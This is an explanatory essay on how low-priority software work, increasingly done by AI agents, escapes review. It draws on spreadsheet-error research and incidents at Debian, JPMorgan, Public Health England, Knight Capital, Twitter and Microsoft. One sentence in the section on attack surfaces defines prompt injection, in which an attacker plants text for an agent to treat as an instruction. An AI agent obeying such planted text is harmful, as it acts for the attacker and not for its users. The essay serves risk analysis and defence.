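# Low-priority work done by AI agents as an unreviewed source of failures and attacks

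## What low-priority work is, and why low priority does not mean low risk

Low-priority work is useful work that people would put off, or never do, if they had to do it themselves. Most organisations that write software have a long backlog of it. Agents have made that backlog much easier to work through. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files and running commands. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

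Much of this work falls into three kinds. A nice-to-have tool is one that people would like but can manage without, such as a dashboard that charts how long each team's tests take. An exploratory script is a short program that someone writes to answer a question, such as whether storing some data differently would be faster, and expects to throw away afterwards. A papercut is a minor annoyance in software or tooling that nobody has found time to fix. A typical fix is a one-word shortcut for a long command that an engineer types many times a day.

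Users of Ubuntu, a free operating system, were using the word "papercut" by 2010. OMG! Ubuntu's *Get involved with the One Hundred Paper Cuts project* (2010) defined it as a trivially fixable usability bug that an average user would run into. Anthropic uses the term more loosely to include restructuring badly organised code, which is not always a small fix. Much low-priority work is glue code, the scripts and settings that connect larger systems and that people rarely treat as products themselves.

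### How a change enters shared code

Teams usually keep their code in a shared repository, and a change can pass several checkpoints on its way in. The author, human or agent, first opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can examine before anyone merges it into the shared code. GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that each request on the code-hosting service has a page showing a description of the change, the discussion about it, the altered lines and the results of any tests.

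Next, automated tests and scans usually run on each change, a practice called continuous integration. The change then goes to code review, where someone, or something, other than its author reads the altered lines, asks questions, and either approves the change or requests a new version. Some parts of the code also have a code owner, a person whose approval the team requires for changes to that part. GitHub reads the owners' names from a file in the repository and automatically requests their review when a pull request changes their code. Once the checks pass and the approvals are in, someone merges the change.

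A team can leave out nearly all of this. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes required reviews, required checks and code-owner approval as optional settings that administrators can turn on for "important branches", the versions of the code that matter most to them. By default, administrators can bypass these rules even when they are on. A small internal tool in its own repository may have none of these settings turned on, and an exploratory script that runs on one engineer's laptop may never become a pull request.

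### Priority and reach

Priority measures the benefit of having the work done. Google's documentation for its Issue Tracker, a system for recording bugs and requests, gives a common scale. A P0 issue, such as a full outage, needs immediate attention and as many people as it takes. A P4 issue needs attention "eventually", because it doesn't affect core functions or other teams' work, or because it concerns only how attractive or pleasant the system is. The scale ranks issues by the harm of leaving them unfixed and doesn't account for the damage a bad fix could do.

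That damage depends on the software's reach, meaning everything it can read, change or trigger, including through the passwords and keys it holds. Low-priority software can have a wide reach. A dashboard, for example, often gets its numbers from a database, so whoever sets it up stores a database username and password in the dashboard software. Grafana Labs' *Data source security in Grafana* explains that in Grafana, the company's dashboard product, any logged-in viewer can do whatever the stored database account is allowed to do, including deleting tables if the account has that permission. A viewer can open the browser's developer tools, see the query behind a chart and send a different one.

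Grafana Labs wrote this in response to a security report that had called the behaviour a vulnerability. It said the behaviour was intended and documented, and that customers are responsible for choosing the right database account. It advises them never to use one that can insert, update or delete data. This is an application of least privilege, the principle of giving software or a person only the access that the task requires. A read-only account may still have too much access, since it may be able to read every customer record. A dashboard that shows one number, and that nobody has opened for a year, can hold the password to such an account.

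Papercut fixes can have even wider effects. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, another free operating system, wanted to silence a stream of warnings about OpenSSL, a library that other programs use for encryption. The warnings came from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Russ Cox, 2008) reconstructs what happened. OpenSSL produces unpredictable numbers by mixing data from several sources into a pool. Its developers had deliberately let it mix in leftover memory too, and Valgrind flags any use of leftover memory as a possible error. Two almost identical lines of code did the mixing. OpenSSL could do without one of them, but the other added the real randomness to the pool.

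The maintainer knew that he did not understand the code, and he asked on the OpenSSL mailing list whether he could remove both lines. Someone who appeared to be an OpenSSL developer replied that he was in favour if it helped with debugging. After the removal, almost the only input to the random number generator that still varied was the number that the operating system assigns to each running program. Debian machines could therefore generate only 32,767 different SSH keys of a given type and size. People use these keys to log in to servers, and an attacker can try that many quickly. The flaw lasted almost two years, until Luciano Bello found it, as Debian announced in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008).

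Cox believed that a proper code review, with the old and new versions of the file side by side, would probably have exposed the mistake. He could not think of a plausible automated test that would have caught it, because each machine's numbers looked perfectly random when examined alone, even though two machines had a good chance of producing the same ones.

Software that affects many systems can do harm with or without an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Agents add to the attack surface because they act on what they read. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The *failure surface* is all the places where a mistake could do harm. The Debian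 flaw belongs to both, because a well-meant mistake broke the random numbers, which gave attackers a way in.

An outage at Google involved no attacker. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an internal password manager that Google engineers had built for a small group of system administrators. On September 27, 2012, the company's transportation team emailed thousands of employees to say that the WiFi password on the commuter buses had changed. So many people looked up the new password that the main copy of the password manager stopped responding. Traffic moved automatically to the backup copy, which failed in the same way. The engineer on call had never dealt with a failure of the service, and recovering it eventually required a power drill. The tool had come to hold passwords that thousands of people needed, but it was still supported as if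 only a few administrators used it.

### An illustrative model of expected loss

NIST's *risk* entry describes risk as typically a function of two things, the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. A simple formula along these lines shows how low-priority changes can add up:

expected loss = N × d × (1 − r) × h

N is the number of changes, d is the chance that a change has a harmful defect, r is the chance that review catches the defect, and h is the average harm if review misses it. The table applies the formula to an imaginary team, using illustrative numbers and arbitrary units for h.

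| | N | d | r | h | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core code | 100 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100 | 200 |
| Low-priority code | 300 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 285 |
| Low-priority code, twice as many changes | 600 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 570 |

Only the value of 0.6 for r has some evidence behind it. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reported that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%. That figure covers all kinds of defects in human-written code, so it is a rough guide at best. The value of 0.05 represents code that almost nobody reads.

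In the core code, five of the 100 changes have a harmful defect. Review catches three, and the other two cause a loss of 100 each. Among the 300 low-priority changes, 15 have a harmful defect, and review catches fewer than one of them on average. A single low-priority change is still less risky, with an expected loss of 0.95 against 2 for a core change. But the total expected loss from low-priority changes is higher, at 285 against 200, because there are three times as many of them and they get almost no review. If agents double the number of low-priority changes and everything else stays the same, that loss doubles to 570.

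The rate of harmful mistakes may well change too. If agents made them half as often as people do, the loss would stay at 285. Reviewers would have to catch two thirds of the harmful defects in all 600 changes to bring the loss down from 570 to the level of the core code by review alone, which is a higher share than the median Boehm and Basili reported. Giving the tools less access would have the same effect without any extra review if it cut the average harm from 20 to about 7.

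An average harm of 20 can also come from a few potentially harmful changes among many harmless ones. Suppose that 294 of the 300 low-priority changes can do no harm, and that a defect in any of the other six would cause a loss of 1,000. The average is still 20 and the expected loss is still 285. Yet the team would see no loss in about three batches out of four, and could reasonably conclude that its light reviewing was working. If reviewers knew which six changes mattered and reviewed them as carefully as core code, the expected loss would fall to 120, and reviewing the other 294 would not reduce it further.

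Real software seems closer to this lopsided picture than to an even spread. Boehm and Basili reported that about half of all modules, the separate parts of a program, have no defects, and that at most 10% of defects cause about 90% of downtime. In nine large IBM products, roughly 0.3% of defects caused about 90% of the downtime. These figures come from big commercial systems, and small internal tools may differ. But most such tools interact with very little else, while a few hold a powerful password or run inside an important system, which suggests that their potential harm is at least as uneven.

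### Why attention follows priority

Reviewers' time is scarce, and an hour spent reviewing a dashboard can't be spent on the product that customers pay for. A team that ranks its work by benefit will tend to rank its reviewing the same way. Anthropic's engineers described a similar approach to deciding what to delegate to Claude. They kept a close eye on high-stakes work, and one said that "throwaway" debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude".

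Small tools also tend to lack an owner. In the example file in GitHub's *About code owners*, one folder has no owner, and anyone with write access to the repository can approve changes to it. Shadow IT is a more extreme case, in which staff use or build software and services without the knowledge of the people responsible for IT, who would normally check them.

Work also gets low priority when people expect the tool to be temporary or to stay small. Google's password manager had run on what Adkins and colleagues call a "best-effort basis" for five years without an outage, and each such year was another reason to spend engineers' time elsewhere.

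Taking less care with low-priority work is often sensible. Boehm and Basili estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop. They also found that in small, noncritical systems, fixing a problem after delivery costs about five times as much as fixing it early, whereas in general it often costs 100 times as much. They allowed that the extra care may not pay for itself in low-criticality, short-lived software.

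Both conditions matter. Careless software is expensive to maintain, and on Boehm and Basili's figures, maintaining it over a typical lifetime uses up everything saved by building it carelessly, even before counting the harm from defects. Nobody can be sure, either, that a program will be short-lived until it has been deleted. Criticality depends on what the software can access, and how much anyone wants the software is a poor guide to that. An exploratory script that reads public data on a laptop, holds no passwords and is deleted within a week needs hardly any review, but the same script needs careful review if it has a key to the customer database, even if it is deleted just as soon.

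## Spreadsheets and shadow IT, 1980s to 2020

Long before AI agents, spreadsheets let people outside IT departments build software that nobody else had time to build for them. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979, and Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Excel followed in the 1980s. Each cell in a spreadsheet's grid can hold a number or a formula that calculates a result from other cells, and writing those formulas is a form of programming even though it looks like filling in a table.

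Many people built their own tools because they could not get what they needed from the IT department. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 academic works on software that staff build or buy for themselves. The two most common explanations, each in 41% of the works, were that official systems fell short and that IT departments did not understand what the business needed. Slow IT departments were mentioned in 21% of the works, and the reviewers attributed this slowness partly to how those departments ranked requests. Much shadow IT was therefore low-priority work for the IT department, even when the people who built it needed it badly.

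*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collected surveys showing how important some spreadsheets had become. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, also notes that many are small calculations that people soon throw away. Researchers who examined all 402 non-trivial spreadsheets in one organisation found that 46% were important or very important to it. In another survey, 256 people each described one spreadsheet they had built, and 42% said that their chief executive used its data. The 42% figure is probably too high, because people asked to pick one spreadsheet may well pick an impressive one.

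Spreadsheet builders also trusted their own work too much. In one experiment that Panko describes, students estimated the chance that they had made an error in a spreadsheet they had just built. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the students had made one. When the researchers later asked the class who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

### How often spreadsheets are wrong

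By 2000, Panko had found seven audits of spreadsheets in real use, covering 367 spreadsheets. The auditors found errors in only 24% of them, but that average depends heavily on one tax audit of 273 spreadsheets, which counted only errors large enough to justify demanding more tax. The audits from 1997 onwards used better methods and found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, for example, found that 91% of the 23 spreadsheets it checked gave results off by at least 5%.

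*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) updated the count to 85 spreadsheets. Inspectors had spent several days on each and found errors in 94% of them. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, and their clients were probably paying to check large or important spreadsheets, so the figure may not apply to a ten-line expense sheet.

Laboratory experiments give a more exact error rate because researchers know the right answer and can count every mistake. Across 14 experiments, 967 people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. Experience seems to help less than expected. In one comparison, business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience did not do significantly better than undergraduates.

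Programmers make mistakes about as often as people who build spreadsheets. In four large sets of industrial data, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. But software companies expect these errors and look for them, while people who build spreadsheets rarely do any formal testing. Panko cites a study of 84 software projects in which testing took 27% to 34% of development resources, and he estimates that software developers remove roughly 90% of errors before delivery.

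A low error rate per cell still makes an error somewhere in a large spreadsheet likely. *Correctness is not enough* is the title of a 2008 paper, *Correctness is not enough*, that gives the formula:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of formulas that are wrong, and n is the number of different formulas, counting copies of the same formula once. Each formula has a 1 − p chance of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. If 1% of formulas are wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 different formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

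| Error rate per formula | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row uses the average error rate from the laboratory experiments. The top row is close to the rate in professional software after several stages of testing, when errors remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines, by Panko's figures. The formula assumes that errors occur independently. If they cluster in the work of a few careless or confused builders, more spreadsheets will be free of errors than the table suggests. But the table roughly matches the experiments, in which most spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells and 51% contained an error.

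Most of these errors probably do little harm. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper about spreadsheets and the 2002 US law on corporate financial reporting, cites two senior spreadsheet auditors who independently suggested that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper" error. The paper acknowledges that hard data are lacking. If the estimate is right, an organisation with 1,000 spreadsheets has about 50 with a serious error and doesn't know which ones they are.

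### How many errors inspectors find

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students looked for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, and the groups found 83%. No group found an error that all its members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

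If every error had been equally easy to find and the students had worked independently, pooling three lists should have caught about 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The lower result suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. Panko reports similar evidence from another experiment, in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than 10% of them found the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14.

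Inspection by three people greatly reduces errors but doesn't make a spreadsheet safe. In a spreadsheet with 100 formulas and an error rate of 3.9%, three inspectors who remove 83% of the errors and add none would lower the rate to about 0.66%, which still leaves a 49% chance of at least one error. Software that scans spreadsheets for errors did worse than people in the tests Panko describes. In one test, the programs caught only 27% of the planted errors.

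### JPMorgan's risk model, 2012

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office managed as much as $350 billion of the bank's assets. Its traders in London built a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, lists bank documents that show the positions growing from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

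The spreadsheets in this case calculated the office's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most that a portfolio should lose on 95 trading days out of 100. The bank set a limit on VaR, so the figure helped determine how much risk the traders could take. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a business-school case study, the office exceeded its limit four days in a row in January 2012.

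An analyst in London was already working on a new VaR model. Someone had to copy the model's data by hand from one Excel spreadsheet and paste it into the next, according to the bank's own task force, which later investigated the losses and is quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. On January 23, the analyst's boss, a trader, told him to "keep the pressure" on the staff who were reviewing the model. The bank approved the model even though the reviewers considered the manual process "error prone", according to the task force's account quoted in ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013).

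According to another internal email that month, the new model would put the office's VaR at an estimated $76 million, compared with more than $115 million under the old one. The email said that "limit issues should therefore cease". The model took effect on January 30, and the reported VaR fell by about half.

To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. Forensic Legibility's *Case 088* explains that one formula divided by their sum instead, which halved the answer. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, for example, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, but dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. Prices therefore seemed to move half as much as they did, and the portfolio looked safer. It is unclear how much of the drop in VaR came from this mistake rather than the new method.

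Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told a Senate committee in June 2012 that the new measure "did effectively increase the amount of risk this unit was able to take", as Treasury & Risk's *Dimon Grilled on Risk Model* (2012) reported. By then the bank had gone back to the old model. The portfolio eventually lost more than $6 billion.

No one independently tested the finished spreadsheets. The analyst who had built the model also ran it, at the request of the manager whose portfolio it measured, according to a passage of the Senate report quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Parts of the model had never been tested. The office also had no chief risk officer of its own until January 2012. The bank's task force, quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, concluded that the office had received "less rigorous scrutiny than client-facing lines of business".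 The bank had watched the office less closely because it had no customers, although it held one of the largest trading books in the industry.

A correct formula might not have prevented the loss. In 2011 and 2012 the portfolio broke every risk limit that the subcommittee examined, but no breach led anyone to analyse whether the trading was too risky. The office's staff repeatedly argued that the measures were wrong. Still, changing or waiving the bank-wide VaR limit required Dimon's approval, so an accurate figure could have forced the bank's top executives to discuss the trading months earlier.

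### England's missing COVID-19 cases, 2020

Public Health England used Excel files to combine positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories. An automatic process then loaded the results into its reporting dashboards. Overnight on October 2, 2020, the agency found that 15,841 cases from the previous eight days were missing from the daily figures. UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* quotes the agency as saying that some files had exceeded the maximum size.

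The agency had been using XLS, an old Excel format that allows only about 65,000 rows per sheet. MobyGeek's *16,000 COVID-19 Cases Were Missing Because The UK Used Microsoft Excel* puts this at about 1,400 cases per file, which implies around 46 rows per case. Once a file was full, the process left out any further cases. The newer XLSX format allows 1,048,576 rows, or about 22,500 cases at the same rate. Switching formats would have delayed the problem, but the process would still have dropped cases whenever a file filled up.

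The files supplied test results for public statistics and for contact tracers, who relied on them to find people who might have caught the virus. People who tested positive received their results as usual, but nobody warned their contacts on time. McDonald (2020), in *England's little Excel problem*, reported that tracers might have missed up to 50,000 close contacts.

Comparing the number of cases in each laboratory's file with the number loaded could have caught the failure on the first day, because the totals would not have matched. The process could also have stopped and alerted someone when a file was full. Checking the formulas cell by cell, as Panko recommends, might not have helped, because the same spreadsheet could work correctly with 1,000 cases and fail with 2,000.

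The agency split the data into smaller files as an immediate fix. Digital Health reported that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament the agency had been using a "legacy system" and that the decision to replace it had been made in July. Work on the replacement was under way when the files filled up.

### Inventories, ranking, controls and bans

*Compliance–Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) describes how some companies began to take spreadsheet errors more seriously in the 2000s because they worried about legal liability. An obvious first step was to list the spreadsheets and other tools that staff had built. Klotz and colleagues describe several ways to compile such a list, including surveying employees, scanning their computers and reviewing help desk requests.

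Inventories can reveal hidden tools, but they are hard to complete. In one survey the reviewers cite, 80% of employees used software that the IT department had not approved, while chief information officers vastly underestimated how common this was. Employees can also get around technical monitoring. The reviewers suggest that offering support may uncover more tools, since it gives people a reason to ask for help.

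Organisations can't check every spreadsheet, so they have to decide which ones to check. Panko cites a study that found 65,806 spreadsheets on departmental servers in just two organisations, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each. He recommends that code inspectors read no more than about 100 lines an hour. At 100 formulas an hour, one person would need around 1,300 working years to inspect them all. Many of the formulas are copies, but even if only one in ten were unique, inspecting the unique ones would take about 130 years.

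Ranking by consequence makes the task manageable. Klotz and colleagues say that organisations need to sort tools by criteria such as how critical they are and how many people use them before deciding how to manage them. British tax inspectors used a version of this approach, in which one inspector using software examined each spreadsheet, mainly for errors that affected the tax due. Panko considers this a reasonable trade-off between the cost of inspection and the number of errors found, though he recommends teams of three or more where accuracy is important.

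A ranking can go out of date quickly. JPMorgan's model was still under review on January 23, 2012, and a week later it was producing the bank's official figures. The English files became dangerous as case numbers grew. An annual inventory could easily have missed either change.

Organisations can require an inspection of their most important tools, restrict who may change them, or hand them over to the IT department. Locking formula cells takes little effort and prevents a common mistake, typing a number over a formula. An Australian mining company found such errors in about 30% of its spreadsheets, but in the studies that Panko reviewed, people locked the cells in half or fewer of all spreadsheets. Panko found much less evidence for general rules about good spreadsheet design. In his own unpublished comparison, putting all the assumptions in a separate section made almost no difference to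 error rates.

Handing a tool to the IT department addresses a different weakness. Often only the one or two employees who built a tool understand it, and it may stop working when they leave. But the transfer puts future changes back in the queue that the builders were trying to avoid. Klotz and colleagues describe a compromise in which the IT department provides the platform and manages the risks, while the staff who need the tool decide what it should do.

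Some organisations tried to ban shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban does not seem reasonable, because it would discourage useful innovation and might have little effect. In one study they cite, 80% of the employees who broke IT rules did not know it. Better official software may not solve the problem either. Another study found that people who used shadow systems considered the official system just as useful as other people did. A ban doesn't remove people's reasons for building their own tools, but it does give them a reason to hide those tools, which prevents the IT department from assessing the risks.

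The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Of the 107 works in the review, 63 used qualitative methods, mostly interviews and case studies, and only 16 were quantitative. The qualitative works help explain why people evade rules, but they can't show how many risky tools a ban prevents. The case for allowing shadow IT also rests partly on benefits such as higher productivity, which may not justify the risk when an error could do serious harm.

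Some researchers therefore support strict bans for critical processes and highly regulated businesses, and the review lists shutting down existing tools as an option when their risks are too high. A narrow ban is probably easier to enforce. For example, a bank can refuse a VaR figure from a hand-operated spreadsheet without having to find every spreadsheet its traders use.

JPMorgan's reviewers knew that its model depended on manual copying, and the British government had already decided to replace the system that lost the COVID-19 cases, so an inventory alone would have done little in either case. Both systems stayed in use because nobody required their operators to fix the known weaknesses first.

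## Internal tools, test systems and leftover code, 2012 to 2024

Professional engineers leave similar weak spots. Technology companies have support tools, test accounts and old code that no customer asks about, and these can have as much access as the products customers pay for. One very expensive trading error and three break-ins between 2012 and 2024 show the harm such tools, accounts and code can do when neglected.

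### Knight Capital's unused code, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated and reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

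Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to stock exchanges to fill them. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing turned Power Peg on.

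In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on August 1. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, where the setting still turned on Power Peg.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending out more orders for each of the 212 customer orders it received. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, accidentally buying about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of them and selling about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

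While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg started running on those too. The same servers had worked with the new code and failed without it, which leaves little doubt about the immediate cause.

The SEC does not report why Knight left Power Peg in place for so long. Deleting it would have brought no visible benefit, and Knight included this in a project only when a new feature needed the old setting. But the code could do anything the router could, including sending millions of orders to the market in Knight's name.

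The router was one of Knight's most important systems, but it had fewer safeguards than other parts of the business. Knight checked for mistaken orders at several earlier stages but had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router. It also had no written procedures for developing and installing the router's code, although other groups at the company had them, and it didn't require a second technician to check each installation. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server.

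Knight's staff also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router. The monitoring program did not display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already.

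In the settlement, Knight paid $12 million and agreed to have an independent consultant review how it developed and installed software and how it limited its trading. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement of a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

An outside review made sense because Knight had responded narrowly to an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check for leftover test data, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

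### Twitter's support tools, 2020

Twitter's support staff used internal tools to help people with their accounts and to review posts that might break the rules. On July 15, 2020, attackers used these tools to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others. They posted messages promising to double any Bitcoin sent to them. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that the attackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven.

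The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated because the attackers had also hijacked the accounts of cryptocurrency companies that it regulates. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020) summarises its findings. The attackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the IT department and persuaded four of them to enter their login details on a fake page. Twitter also required multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, so when the attackers used the stolen details, the system prompted the employees to confirm the login. Some of them did, and the attackers stole more than $118,000 in Bitcoin.

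Some of the employees the attackers first targeted had no access to the account tools. According to Twitter, the attackers used those employees' logins to learn how the company worked, then targeted colleagues who did have access.

Twitter's internal support tools could reset an account and override its owner's security settings, so even a strong password didn't protect an account from someone using them. The department's report, quoted in The Chain Bulletin's *New York DFS Reveals Twitter Cybersecurity Issues*, found that more than 1,000 employees had access to the tools. Twitter had about 186 million daily users at the time and needed many people to support them.

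Former employees said Twitter's leaders had known about the risk for years. *Twitter's Security Woes Included Broad Access to User Accounts* (Robertson, Mehrotra and Wagner, 2020) reported that security staff raised the issue with the board almost every year from 2015 to 2019. Two former security officials said the company put off dealing with it for other priorities, including other security work. Four people familiar with the staff's presentations said these did not always describe the problem as urgent.

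Twitter disputed the former employees' account of its oversight. But its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told investors after the attack that the company "fell behind" on restricting its internal tools.

Twitter had also had smaller incidents. In 2017 a support worker, on his last day at the company, temporarily deleted President Donald Trump's account. Two former employees told Robertson and colleagues that in 2017 and 2018 some contractors had used the internal tools to look up celebrities' personal data. Twitter logged these lookups, so some contractors created fake support requests to make them look legitimate. Even when a logged lookup had a matching request, someone still had to check whether the request was genuine.

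After the attack, Twitter sharply reduced access to its tools while it investigated. It warned that support would be slower, temporarily stopped users from downloading their data, and sped up existing security projects. New York's Department of Financial Services proposed a dedicated cybersecurity regulator for large social media companies, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020).

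### Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023

When someone logs in to an online service, the login system can issue a token, a piece of data that identifies them. The system signs the token with a secret cryptographic key, and the service checks the signature before letting them in. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

In May and June 2023 a group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read other people's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, counts 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts as victims. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

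Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Companies regularly replace, or "rotate", such keys so that a stolen one eventually stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

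The key was among the most sensitive things Microsoft owned, but replacing it was routine work that the company could put off. Microsoft had already had a visible outage to which replacing keys contributed, and leaving them in place seemed harmless. The Board criticised Microsoft for stopping manual key replacement and for failing to prioritise an automatic process.

A consumer key should not have worked for business email. But customers had asked for a single place where their software could look up the active keys for both kinds of account, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the code that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, the old key, though itself unchanged, could give access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

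The State Department discovered the break-in in mid-June 2023, when its security staff received alerts from a rule they had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log that Microsoft offered only with a more expensive licence. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated anyway. Knight's staff had received a more specific warning in the 97 emails, but nobody at Knight was responsible for acting on it.

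Nobody has established how the attackers got the key. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. Microsoft soon realised it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

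This uncertainty limits what we can learn from the case about replacing keys. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, it would not have worked in 2023, no matter how the attackers got it. But if they could have stolen a newer key the same way, replacing the old one would not have kept them out for long.

Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on June 24, 2023, and fixed the flaw that let the key open business email. It also replaced its other signing keys, issuing the new ones from the system for business accounts, which it considered safer. The Board suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider delaying new features until the company had made substantial security improvements.

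### Microsoft's old test account, 2023 to 2024

In late November 2023, a different group got into Microsoft by guessing a password. The US and British governments identify the group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the attackers tried a few likely passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid being blocked. One worked on an old test account that didn't have multifactor authentication. The account was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings.

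The attackers then found and took over an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and used the old one to give those applications permission to open employees' mailboxes. In its first announcement, Microsoft (2024) said that the attackers had accessed a "very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. At first the attackers were looking for information about themselves. Microsoft detected them on January 12, 2024, at least six weeks after they got in.

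Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked how an old test account could have access to executives' email. Microsoft's guidance partly answers this by describing the test application, but it doesn't explain why anyone gave the application so much access or why it still had it. No product depended on the account, so Microsoft had little reason to spend time on it.

Microsoft already had a policy that would have helped, but nobody had applied it to the old test tenant. The company said that if the same team set up the tenant today, the policy would ensure that it had multifactor authentication.

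Microsoft also underestimated the damage at first, saying it had no evidence that the attackers had reached its source code. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that nearly two months later, Microsoft announced that they had accessed some of its source code and internal systems.

After the break-in, Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to its old systems immediately, even if this disrupted its business. It advised customers to check which accounts and applications had powerful permissions, and to look especially closely at any they did not recognise or no longer used. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* in April that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to clear up its outdated technology. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many old accounts still had too much access.

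### Access that outlives ownership

Software can keep its access after it loses its owner and reviewers. Someone has to give a new tool access before it can work, but nothing forces anyone to remove that access when people stop using the tool. Removing access takes time and might break something, and nobody notices if it goes well, so cleaning up old software is also low-priority work.

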